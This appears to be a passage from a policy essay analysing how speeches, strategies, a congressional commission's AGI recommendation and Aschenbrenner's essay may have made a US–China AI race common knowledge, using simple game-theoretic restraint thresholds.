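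In a 2002 review of Chwe's book, Juliette Rouchier complains that he explains events after the fact and neglects history and existing symbols. The charge of neglect is a little unfair, since he discusses both. The complaint about after-the-fact explanation is more serious, because it is easy to decide in hindsight that any influential event must have created common knowledge. Rouchier also points out that people can ask each other what they think. That works well among neighbours, but a government that asks a rival about its plans may not get an honest answer.

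### Five questions for an AI race

Researchers are less likely to explain everything after the fact if they ask the same questions about every speech, report or essay that might have made an AI race common knowledge.

1. Did both governments receive the message? Wide coverage in the press doesn't guarantee that it reached the people who make decisions. A translation, an official reply or a citation in a policy document would be better evidence.
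2. Does each know that the other received it? People can easily get this wrong. At a Xerox research laboratory, a psychologist was changing her clothes near a video link to a colleague's office. He had covered his camera, so her screen was blank, and she assumed that he couldn't see her either. But her own camera was still on. Officials who write for a domestic audience may likewise forget that a rival is reading.
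3. Do they read it alike? Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" commercial of 1964 cut from a girl counting petals to a nuclear explosion. It never mentioned his opponent, Barry Goldwater, who had supported the use of tactical nuclear weapons. American viewers made the connection and could expect other viewers to make it too. A foreign viewer who didn't know about Goldwater might have missed the point.
4. Do they believe it? A public speech makes it common knowledge that the speaker said something, but not that it is true. Listeners may think the speaker wants a bigger budget or more votes.
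5. Exactly which proposition became common knowledge? It might be that a race exists, that the United States means to race, or that China does.

The three propositions in the last question have different effects. If it becomes common knowledge that both governments are racing, each has good reason to continue. If it becomes common knowledge only that the United States intends to race, China will race in response, even if it would have preferred that both hold back. The United States may then point to China's reaction as proof that it was right to race.

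Suppose instead that an American official announces that China is racing. Chinese leaders already know their own plans, so they learn nothing about China from the announcement, but they may learn what Washington believes. If China is a conditional restrainer and had put the chance of American restraint at 80%, it now has reason to think the United States expects China to race and will therefore race too. Once China's estimate falls below two-thirds, China races. Even if the announcement was false when the official made it, it becomes true because Chinese leaders think Washington believes it.

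If Chinese leaders think the official was only speaking for effect, their estimate may hardly change. How much it changes therefore depends largely on who is speaking and whether the rival thinks that person speaks for the government.

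## What officials say about an AI race

The president's words are the most likely to be taken abroad as the position of the United States, and Donald Trump has said many times that there is an AI race and that the United States will win it. Chinese leaders mostly reject the word "race" or accept it only in a friendlier sense. A government that would hold back if it trusted its rival could talk in either way, and so could one that wouldn't, but each side has to judge the other partly by such statements.

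### The American texts

In July 2025, the White House published the Trump administration's national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, with "Winning the Race" at the top of its cover. The introduction carries the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who were then advising the president on science, AI and national security. They write that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", compare this with the space race, and call it imperative that America and its allies win.

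Officials expect the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Many of their recommendations follow from that, including fewer regulations, more data centres and power stations, exports of American chips and models, and quicker adoption in slow-moving fields such as health care. A country could win this sort of race by selling more than its rival, without being first to AGI.

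Other recommendations in the plan treat China as a security threat. They call for officials to tighten export controls on AI chips, gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan also calls for testing frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Even so, removing rules and helping companies get computing power counts as racing in the sense used here.

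Trump promoted the plan in a speech in Washington on 23 July. In a clip that the White House publicised, he said that America had "started the AI race" and declared that it would win. Sacks (2025) wrote three days later that Trump had declared an AI race much as John F. Kennedy declared the space race. But Sacks also quotes Trump as saying that America was suddenly in this competition "whether we like it or not". A Chinese official could cite the remark in the clip as an admission that America started the race, and an American official could cite the one Sacks quotes in defence.

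In November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order on AI for science. It opens by describing a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs.

The order requires the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train AI models for science on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. It gave officials 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one. The order doesn't mention China or AGI, and it directs officials to look for chances to collaborate with scientists abroad.

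Scientific American reported that the order set no defined budget and came after massive cuts to research funding at federal agencies. The Manhattan Project comparison is therefore a poor guide to the size of the programme. The comparison also has a historical basis, since the Department of Energy and its laboratories grew out of the wartime project, as the order points out. A White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), used the Apollo moon programme as its model instead. A foreign analyst could reasonably find a comparison to the moon landing less alarming than one to a secret bomb programme.

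Trump told CNBC in early July 2026 that whoever was number one would "really win the race" and that the United States was "substantially number one", as quoted in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some guard rails, but wanted "as little as possible".

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. When reporters asked Trump about this the next day, he said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

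Trump's remarks are about payoffs as well as intentions. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies a very large prize, and "things that won't happen" implies very little danger. A president who believed both would probably rather build alone than have both sides hold back, so reassurance from China would not be enough to stop him. Trump may not have meant everything he said, since he was answering questions between golf shots and also said "we can put guardrails".

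### Congress

American lawmakers use much the same language. On 11 June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing titled *AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance*. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that the United States could not let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge in AI. Senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for America's future, and that the leading nation would "command the high ground in military power". *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes support from both parties for keeping the American lead.

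That agreement did not extend to how fast to develop AI. In the September debate, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some safety measures" but worried about losing America's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted decisive action to slow development, as ABC11 reports. Neither offered a concrete proposal. A Chinese official judging how likely America was to hold back would have had to decide how much weight to give each man's position. The official would also have had to consider the congressional commission that has called for a race to AGI, though it can't make policy.

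### The Chinese texts

China also set a national target in 2017, when its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. An American reader could fairly take that as a plan to overtake the United States, but the target is for leading an industry rather than building AGI, and the plan came out more than five years before ChatGPT.

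More recent Chinese policy has concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, argue that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They point to the AI+ Initiative, which promotes adoption, and say most influential policy advisers in China doubt AGI is imminent. They had seen no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. This is a good reason not to treat every Chinese AI plan as a bid for AGI. But their argument relies on public documents and known advisers, so it can't rule out a secret programme, and opinions in Beijing may have changed since.

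In 2026 Chinese officials repeatedly had to respond to talk of an AI race. On 5 June a journalist asked the foreign ministry about a view in the Western media that the global AI race had become a struggle for supremacy between China and the United States. The spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to the official English version in Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). The Chinese wording, in 新京报's *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？* (2026), is closer to saying that AI should not *slide into* competition and confrontation. That suggests rivalry is a danger still to be avoided, whereas the English could describe a rivalry already under way.

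The Chinese headline uses the word *jingsai* for the race, which can mean anything from a school mathematics contest to an arms race, so the translator has to choose how threatening the English sounds.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following month, President Xi Jinping asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and keep decisions secure when algorithms are involved (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He then called for open innovation and wider industrial use, AI that is always under human control, respect for different cultures, and a strong role for the United Nations (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026).

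Xinhua's summary mentions neither AGI nor a date for reaching it, and the first of Xi's points is largely about industry, although his remarks on thinking machines and human control could reflect concern about very advanced AI. On security, he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, or putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but American chip controls are an obvious target.

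Xi used the conference to announce a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026) calls the organization a public good for improving global governance. Governance soon seemed to be another area of rivalry. In August a journalist asked about a report that Washington would tell members of an American-backed AI partnership not to join "duplicative initiatives". Spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed "camp-based confrontation" and hoped that everyone would abandon the "zero-sum mentality", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

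Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, gave the clearest Chinese statement about the word "race" in a Newsweek interview at the end of September. He said relations should be "a race of catching up with one another", without a winner and a loser. He rejected an "arms race" and called for both sides to install "guardrails and brakes". ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes him as accepting that there might also be competition.

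Chinese officials object to a contest that one country wins at the other's expense, and to the export controls and exclusive partnerships that come with it, but they don't deny that they are competing. In November, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) asked business leaders more generally whether countries should "work together or against each other".

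That position suits a country that wants joint restraint, but also a trailing country that wants the leader to slow down and share its technology.

### Two audiences for the same words

Politicians usually talk about an AI race to persuade people at home, but the rival hears them too. The rival may discount the words as campaigning or salesmanship, or take them as a statement of intent.

Trump's July 2025 speech shows that officials can have mixed purposes when they talk about AI. The official record of *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) indexes the speech under China, semiconductor manufacturing and tariffs, but also under illegal immigration, the 2024 election and transgender athletes. Trump mentioned the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, among others. Carvão's *AI Action Plan Channels Rally Energy, Ignites US Policy Debate* (2025) describes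 a combination of "campaign-style showmanship" and concrete policy.

Fox News quotes Kratsios as saying that winning the race was "non-negotiable". American voters take that as determination, but a Chinese diplomat preparing for talks on AI might wonder whether the United States would compromise on anything.

Companies have their own reasons to talk this way. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note in The Wire China that American AI firms have invoked Chinese AGI when asking for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and freedom from state regulation. If Chinese officials don't distinguish these companies from the US government, they may mistake lobbying for national policy.

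Race talk harms trust less when the rival thinks a peaceful government would probably have said the same thing. Suppose Chinese officials see an 80% chance that the United States is a conditional restrainer, and then hear its president promise to win. They are sure a committed racer would make this promise. If they think a conditional restrainer with an election coming would make it 90% of the time, their estimate falls only to about 78%. If they think a conditional restrainer would make it 40% of the time, their estimate falls to about 62%, which is too low for restraint even if every conditional restrainer would hold back.

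With these numbers, the promise doesn't undermine restraint as long as a conditional restrainer would make it at least half the time. So a president known for bluster may do less damage by making it than a careful president would.

American officials can also misjudge how Chinese officials took the promise. If Chinese officials dismiss it but American officials think the Chinese took it literally, the Americans will expect China to race and will race themselves.

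Friendly statements have the opposite weakness. They are often cheap talk, meaning that the speaker faces no penalty for making them and isn't bound by them. If a government committed to racing would call for "guardrails and brakes" as readily as one that would hold back if its rival did, Xie's interview gives American officials no reason to change their estimate. He chose an American magazine, which suggests that he wanted to influence them, and a careful reader would take that into account too.

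Chinese commentary shows both kinds of reading. In June 2026, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), by a writer for the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the two presidents' agreement to hold talks on AI. It also accused "some" American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. This is a form of discounting, because it separates what the two presidents agreed from what other Americans say.

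Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that, during the September debate over slowing down, some Chinese experts thought that Americans who wanted to slow AI and Americans who wanted to press on both aimed to contain China. An official who believed this would learn nothing from either kind of statement, and even a sincere American call for restraint would fail to convince them. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and drew on the Chinese newspaper Global Times, so the article isn't good evidence of what Chinese leaders think. The suspicion had some basis, however. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that, two days after Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry was responding to another of his proposals, that the United States should curb China's AI capabilities.

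### An early count of race language

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure this kind of talk before the current AI boom. For *Mainframes*, they searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI as a race between two or more governments or companies. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

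They then sorted each use of the frame by its purpose, which could be to explain the state of the world, to motivate people to change it, or to criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, but motivation and criticism made up a growing share. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Among foreign institutions, the French and Russian governments stood out for this use.

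The number of articles that framed AI as a race rose over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Reporters were writing more about the race partly because they were writing more about AI. Counts of race headlines today also need to be adjusted for the total number of AI articles.

These findings describe the 2010s, and the researchers called them provisional. All three outlets publish in English and two are American, so the study can't show how Chinese officials talked to a Chinese audience. A count of articles also can't show whether readers believed them. The study's most useful result here is the distinction between explaining and motivating. A rival who hears "we are in a race" needs to know whether the speaker is reporting a fact, asking for money, or, as is often the case, doing both.

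### Two texts, five questions

The five questions about public events help separate what official texts, such as the Action Plan and Xi's Shanghai keynote, make common knowledge from what they merely assert.

Both governments could easily have received both texts, because the White House published its plan and Xinhua published Xi's speech in English on the day he gave it. Proof that a decision-maker read either one would require something like an official reply. Mao's answer in June does show that American-style race talk in general reaches the foreign ministry.

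Each side can also be fairly sure that the other knows this. Officials who write a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" must expect Chinese readers, and those readers can infer that they were expected. A government web page called *AI Action Plan* also repeats the plan's opening sentence about the race, so even people who never opened the plan may see it.

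The two sides are much less likely to interpret the texts the same way. Americans remember the space race as a peaceful contest that their country won. A Chinese reader may pay more attention to the passage about denying "foreign adversaries" access to advanced chips. Even the American wording varies, with the winner gaining "economic and military benefits" in the plan and "economic and security benefits" on the web page. In Xi's speech, "human control" could mean keeping AI under human authority, but a suspicious American might take it to mean that the Chinese government wants to control what AI tells its citizens.

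Governments' beliefs about each other depend on what each one does as well as what it writes. On the day of his speech, Trump signed three executive orders, including one to promote AI exports and one to speed up permits for data centres. The orders make the plan more credible, but they don't show whether the United States is a committed racer, because a conditional restrainer that distrusted China would do the same. Xi's announcement of a new organisation for cooperation on AI is also more than words, but such a body needn't limit anyone's training runs, so a committed racer could have founded it too.

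The plan comes close to making it common knowledge that the United States intends to race, but it does less to establish that China is racing. Trump writes in its epigraph of "global competitors" who "race to exploit these technologies", from which Chinese leaders can learn only what he thinks or wants others to think. Xi's speech establishes that China wants the world to see it as a supporter of human control and shared governance. Neither the plan's introduction nor Xinhua's summary of the speech contains an offer to hold back if the other side does, which is what a government willing to do the same would most need to hear.

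### The case for race language

Officials have reasonable grounds for talking about a race, the simplest being that the contest may be real. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration wasn't exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. One of them, from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called it "an AI arms race". An investment firm isn't a neutral judge, but even Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who reject the claim that China is racing to AGI, say that Chinese companies have set the world standard for open-source models. The word "race" covers both competition over products, standards and customers, which clearly exists, and a Chinese sprint to AGI, for which the evidence is much weaker.

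Race language can also mobilise people. A data centre needs chips, land, electricity and customers, and each supplier is more willing to invest if it expects the others to. When a president publicly declares a national race, they all have a reason to expect this. This is Chwe's mechanism operating within one country. The White House reinforced it by publishing praise from businesses in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). There, Aaron Levie of the software company Box applauds the "mission to win the AI race", where other firms can see it. Grand comparisons don't always come with funding, as the Genesis order shows.

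Some of that investment could make AI safer. Trump argued in September that winning would help deal with the risks, presumably because the leading country would have more say over how the technology develops. A country that is well ahead has time to pause and test. But it has to be willing to use its lead that way, and Trump, who dismisses the warnings, gives little sign that he would.

American officials could also defend such talk as deterrence. If Chinese leaders thought that the United States was complacent, they might hope to race alone and collect the payoff of 3 or even 5. By loudly declaring its determination, the United States tells them that it would match a sprint, which would leave both sides with 2. A government that wanted restraint could make this argument sincerely.

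But deterrence works by making restraint the rival's better option. If a president says "we will race if you do, and slow down if you verifiably do", this discourages a Chinese sprint and gives China a reason to hold back. An unconditional promise to win also discourages hopes of an easy victory, but it leaves Chinese leaders who would hold back if the United States did with no better response than to race. The sentence that the White House chose to publicise from the July 2025 speech was an unconditional promise to win.

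## The congressional commission that called for a race to AGI

Trump's AI plan describes a race that the United States could win by selling more chips and models than China does. Eight months before he announced it, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had called for a race to AGI itself. That proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report to Congress, published on 19 November 2024.

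Congress created the Commission in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to keep watch on China and the executive branch. Party leaders in Congress choose its 12 members. ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* is an interview with two of them, Mike Kuiken and Leland Miller. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, chose Kuiken, who used to work for him, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, chose Miller. The Commission usually holds six public hearings a year, receives classified briefings and publishes a report of about 800 pages.

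The Commission can't pass laws, fund programmes or give orders to government departments, and Congress can ignore its advice. Its influence is informal. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the Commission, though the bill hadn't passed when he spoke. He also said members of Congress deal with the "alligators closest to the boat" while the Commission looks further ahead. Its recommendations are therefore a poor guide to what the government is already doing.

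### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), the first recommendation is for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It would have two main parts:

- Congress would let the executive branch sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money.
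- The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest in a system that lets the government move its orders ahead of a supplier's other customers.

The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme, and it doesn't mention the danger of losing control of AGI. It also includes no offer to slow down if China does, so it is a proposal to race regardless of what China does.

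The commission's definition of AGI is also loose. It describes systems that would at least match people in every kind of thinking, but would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Most researchers use "AGI" to mean systems that match people, while systems that beat the best people at everything are closer to superintelligence. A Chinese official trying to work out how much the United States hoped to gain would want to know which one the commission meant.

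All 12 members voted for the report, which shows agreement across the parties. Because they cast a single vote on all 32 recommendations, it's unclear how strongly each member supported this one.

### The evidence about China

The recommendation comes from a chapter called *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which gives plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. It covers the 2017 plan with its 2030 target and cites an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese chipmaking had passed $150 billion since 2014. Chinese government departments aimed to raise China's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. The Chinese military was buying AI for unmanned vehicles and for processing intelligence.

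A government might do all of this because it wanted better factories and weapons, without any plan to build AGI. The chapter also describes China as mostly behind. Chinese manufacturers trailed by about five years in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, thought Chinese firms were at least two years behind American ones in AI. China had joined the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and had met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. The Commission thought this engagement was superficial and pointed out that China had been unwilling to make firm commitments on military AI.

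The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the recommendation on the day it came out. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely replied that the report offered no evidence for this, since it mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to it. He noted that China's 2017 plan set a target of a trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030, which seemed to him like ordinary industrial ambition because it was only a little more than market analysts were forecasting anyway.

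Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens, but by then the warning had helped justify a large military build-up.

He also found technical mistakes. The chapter refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI as a closed model when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the text behind the Commission's top recommendation, though they don't make the Commission wrong about China.

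Lovely's main criticism seems right, but the Commission's members may have known things they couldn't publish, because the Commission puts some of what it learns from classified briefings in a secret annex. A lack of evidence that China was racing also isn't evidence that it was holding back. The 2017 industrial plan is now nine years old, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want today.

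But Kuiken defended the proposal to Axios in February 2025 without appealing to secret evidence. He said that when he first put the idea to his colleagues, he had told them to assume China might surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said complacency worried him more than light regulation did. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just impressed American observers with a new model, which gave these warnings some force. The model showed that a Chinese company could move quickly, but not that the Chinese government had chosen to race to AGI.

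Kuiken's argument about what to do without evidence has some merit. In the race example, a government needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, so it can have good reason to race without proof that the rival is racing. But an official who always assumes China may be secretly ahead will never be that sure, and so will race even against a rival that would have held back.

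Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken accepted that there were risks, but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. His comparison left out the case in which neither side builds it, an omission similar to one in the British army's 1903 railway memorandum.

### From a recommendation to a headline

Far more people read news stories about the report than read the report itself. Lovely complained that Reuters had run Helberg's claim about China unchallenged in a story of about 300 words. Readers learned that a member of an official commission thought China was racing to AGI, but had no way to tell that the commission's report didn't support that claim.

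Some outlets attributed the Commission's advice carefully. SpaceNews credited the 2024 recommendations to "a congressional advisory body". Headlines have less room for attribution. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) begins with Congress and credits the advice to a "panel" only in its last word. When the 2026 report came out, the Chinese-language headline at Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government, called it the US Congress's annual report on China, and readers could learn only from the article that the Commission had written it.

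The difference could change what a rival does. Suppose Chinese officials see an 80% chance that the United States is a conditional restrainer. They hear that an advisory body wants a race to AGI, which they think would happen 80% of the time if the United States were a committed racer and 60% of the time if it were a conditional restrainer. Their estimate falls only to 75%, which leaves room for restraint. Now suppose they instead believe that Congress has decided to fund the race, which they think would happen 80% of the time if the United States were a committed racer but only 20% of the time if it were a conditional restrainer. Their estimate falls to 50%, and they race.

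Congress doesn't appear to have created the programme the commission recommended. Axios mentioned no bill to do so in February 2025, when lawmakers were busy with the budget. The Genesis Mission used the Manhattan Project comparison a year after the report, but did not adopt the goal of AGI. American companies kept trying to build AGI with private money.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

| | Number of recommendations | Prominent proposals on technology | AGI programme |
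|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | 32 | A Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI | First recommendation |
| **2025** | 28 | "Quantum First" by 2030, tighter control of AI chips, and one classified proposal | Not among the nine public key recommendations |
| **2026** | 30 | Checks on Chinese AI models, conditions on chip exports, a national data initiative | Not in Radio Free Asia's summary |

Each year the Commission marks ten recommendations as the most important. Nine of the ten in its *2025 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) are public, and none of those nine proposes an AGI programme. One would let Chinese customers rent the most advanced permitted AI chips through the cloud but not buy them. Another, "Quantum First", would set a national goal of gaining an advantage by 2030 in quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster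 than ordinary computers.

The Commission explained its quantum goal by saying that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its best work. Judging by Kuiken's defence of the 2024 AGI proposal, that proposal seems to have rested on a similar presumption, but the Commission didn't say so at the time. Stating the presumption is an improvement because it lets readers in both countries see that the Commission is presuming this.

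The remaining key recommendation, second on the 2025 list, concerns "advanced technology competition" between the United States and China. The Commission disclosed that it was giving Congress this advice but put the text in a classified annex, so a suspicious rival can assume the worst about what it says. The recommendation may have nothing to do with AGI, but a Chinese analyst who remembered the top recommendation of 2024 could reasonably wonder whether the programme had gone secret.

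By 2026, the two people who had defended the AGI programme to Axios were leading the Commission, Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on what it calls China's bid to control the AI "stack", from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia describes the main AI proposals. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need independent security assessments and time-limited approval before Americans could use them for purposes such as critical infrastructure. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales didn't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

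A short summary of 30 recommendations could leave out an AGI programme, but that would be odd if the programme were still the top recommendation. The proposals Radio Free Asia describes are about who uses whose models and who gets scarce chips. A government could adopt them whether or not it would hold back from AGI if China held back too.

The report came out on 18 November, the day Trump arrived in Shenzhen and Xi met him at the airport. The timing was probably routine, since the Commission had published on 19 November in 2024 and on 18 November in 2025. But Chinese officials who didn't know this could have taken the timing as a deliberate insult, or as a sign that Congress didn't share the president's friendlier tone.

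### How Beijing sees the Commission

In July 2026, Schriver and Kuiken led a delegation to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. It was the Commission's first such trip since 2019, according to Li (2026), in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip*. They discussed AI, among other subjects, with Chinese officials and people from think tanks, but some of China's leading technology companies refused to meet them. Observers cited by Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, thought the refusals showed a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy.

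Kuiken called the failure to get these meetings "a data point", according to *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). The same article quotes David Zhang, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, who thought anything a Chinese executive said might appear in the next annual report as grounds for new restrictions. The delegation had also arrived just as the United States was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models.

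So a company with nothing to hide had good reason to stay away, which makes Kuiken's data point weak evidence. Suppose he had thought there was a 50% chance that a given company was hiding an AGI project. If a company with such a project would certainly refuse to meet him, and one without would refuse 80% of the time, a refusal should raise his estimate only to 56%.

Denis Simon, a longtime scholar of Chinese technology, told reporters that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policymaking rather than a neutral fact-finder. Official Chinese statements fit this description. In 2025 the foreign ministry said that the Commission had no credibility and that its report was itself false information, according to another Guancha article on the trip. Yet the Chinese embassy in Washington welcomed the visit and hoped it would give the Americans a more balanced picture of China. Chinese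 officials evidently distrust what the Commission says about their country but think it matters enough in Washington to be worth talking to.

The Commission doesn't seem to be best known in China for its AGI proposal. Guancha recalled the 2024 report for its call to end China's permanent normal trade relations with the United States. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang, 2026), an article on China Economic Net, mentioned the 2025 report's demands for tighter export controls. But journalists choose what will interest their readers, and Chinese officials who work on AI may remember the 2024 report differently.

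### What a rival could learn from the report

The five questions about public events are easier to answer for the Commission's reports in general than for its AGI proposal. The reports reach China quickly. The Commission published a study of Chinese data policy on 18 August 2026, and Guancha published an article about it the next morning. The headline mocked the Americans for complaining that China had every advantage and concluding that they must copy it. Each side also knows that the other is paying attention, because China's foreign ministry publicly criticises the reports and the commissioners visit China and talk about how they were received.

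The two sides may not read the reports the same way. An official in Washington would see the 2024 recommendation as one of 32 from a body that Congress often ignores, but a foreign official could mistake a unanimous report from both parties' appointees for settled national policy. The risk is greater when the report's first recommendation borrows the name of a secret weapons programme. Simon's account suggests that Beijing usually avoids this mistake.

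Chinese officials could learn from the Commission without believing it. If China wasn't racing to AGI in 2024, they could infer from Helberg's remark to Reuters that at least one well-connected American either misunderstood China's plans or was willing to misdescribe them. Either would be a reason to expect less American restraint.

At most, the report could have made it common knowledge that 12 people chosen by the leaders of both parties wanted the United States to race. It couldn't show that the president or Congress agreed with them, or that China was racing.

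Two years on, Chinese officials can see that no such programme has appeared in public, which should have eased any alarm. But Congress seems to have let the idea lapse without openly rejecting it. Chinese officials could take this to mean that American lawmakers thought a race to AGI was a bad idea, or that they thought American companies were already winning it without help from Congress.

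## Essays that told both sides a race had begun

On 4 June 2024, five months before the Commission published its proposal, Leopold Aschenbrenner put online a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in which he predicted that the American government would end up building AGI itself. OpenAI had fired him that April. He held no official post, so his words couldn't commit the United States to anything. But people in AI companies, investment firms and government passed the essay around, and each could see that others were reading it too.

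### How readers become an audience

Someone who reads an essay alone learns what the author thinks but not who else has read it. They start to learn that once people cite the essay, argue about it and assign it to students. In a small group whose members mostly know each other, this can happen quickly. Aschenbrenner guesses in his last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, that a few hundred people understand what is coming. He thinks he knows everyone who could plausibly run a government AGI project, either directly or through one other person. In a group like that, as in Chwe's kite, people can learn what their contacts have told each other.

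Much of the essay's content was already familiar to this group. An AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner had written up what was common wisdom inside the leading AI companies. Ricardo Lagos's televised accusation against Pinochet also repeated what many people were saying in private. After June 2024, a researcher who expected AGI by 2027 and a struggle with China could mention the essay and assume colleagues would recognise the argument.

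Teachers have since widened the audience. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, includes a chapter among its recorded readings. Aalborg University in Denmark assigns the chapter on China and describes it on the course page as one of the most hawkish mainstream views of AI governance.

Fortune compares the essay to the "Long Telegram", the 1946 cable in which the American diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. Unlike Kennan, who was writing to his own government, Aschenbrenner posted his warning where Chinese officials could read it.

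### What Aschenbrenner argued

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give whoever had it complete military dominance. He compares a lead of one to three years with the technological advantage that let an American-led coalition defeat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. Such a lead might even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

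He thinks China could compete for this prize. It could make adequate AI chips, though they might deliver only a third to a half as much performance per dollar. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, so it might build the largest data centres faster. And American companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal the algorithms it lacked.

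Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI". He expected this to happen as AI companies' revenues and data centres grew, and did not claim that the Chinese government was already making an all-out effort to build AGI. He admitted that he didn't know the CCP's intentions, but thought Americans should assume they would face a "full-throated" Chinese effort.

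In the race example, this assumption puts p close to zero, so a government that accepts it will race. But if China hasn't decided yet, seeing Americans prepare for a race could affect its decision. Hanania raises this worry in the title of *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*. Aschenbrenner could answer that trillion-dollar data centres would alert China whether or not anyone wrote about them. In that case, his essay could at most have alerted China sooner.

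Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind permanently. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would fear that the other would do the same. This would be a prisoner's dilemma if each were tempted enough to break the treaty even when sure the other would keep it, but an assurance game if each would break it only out of fear.

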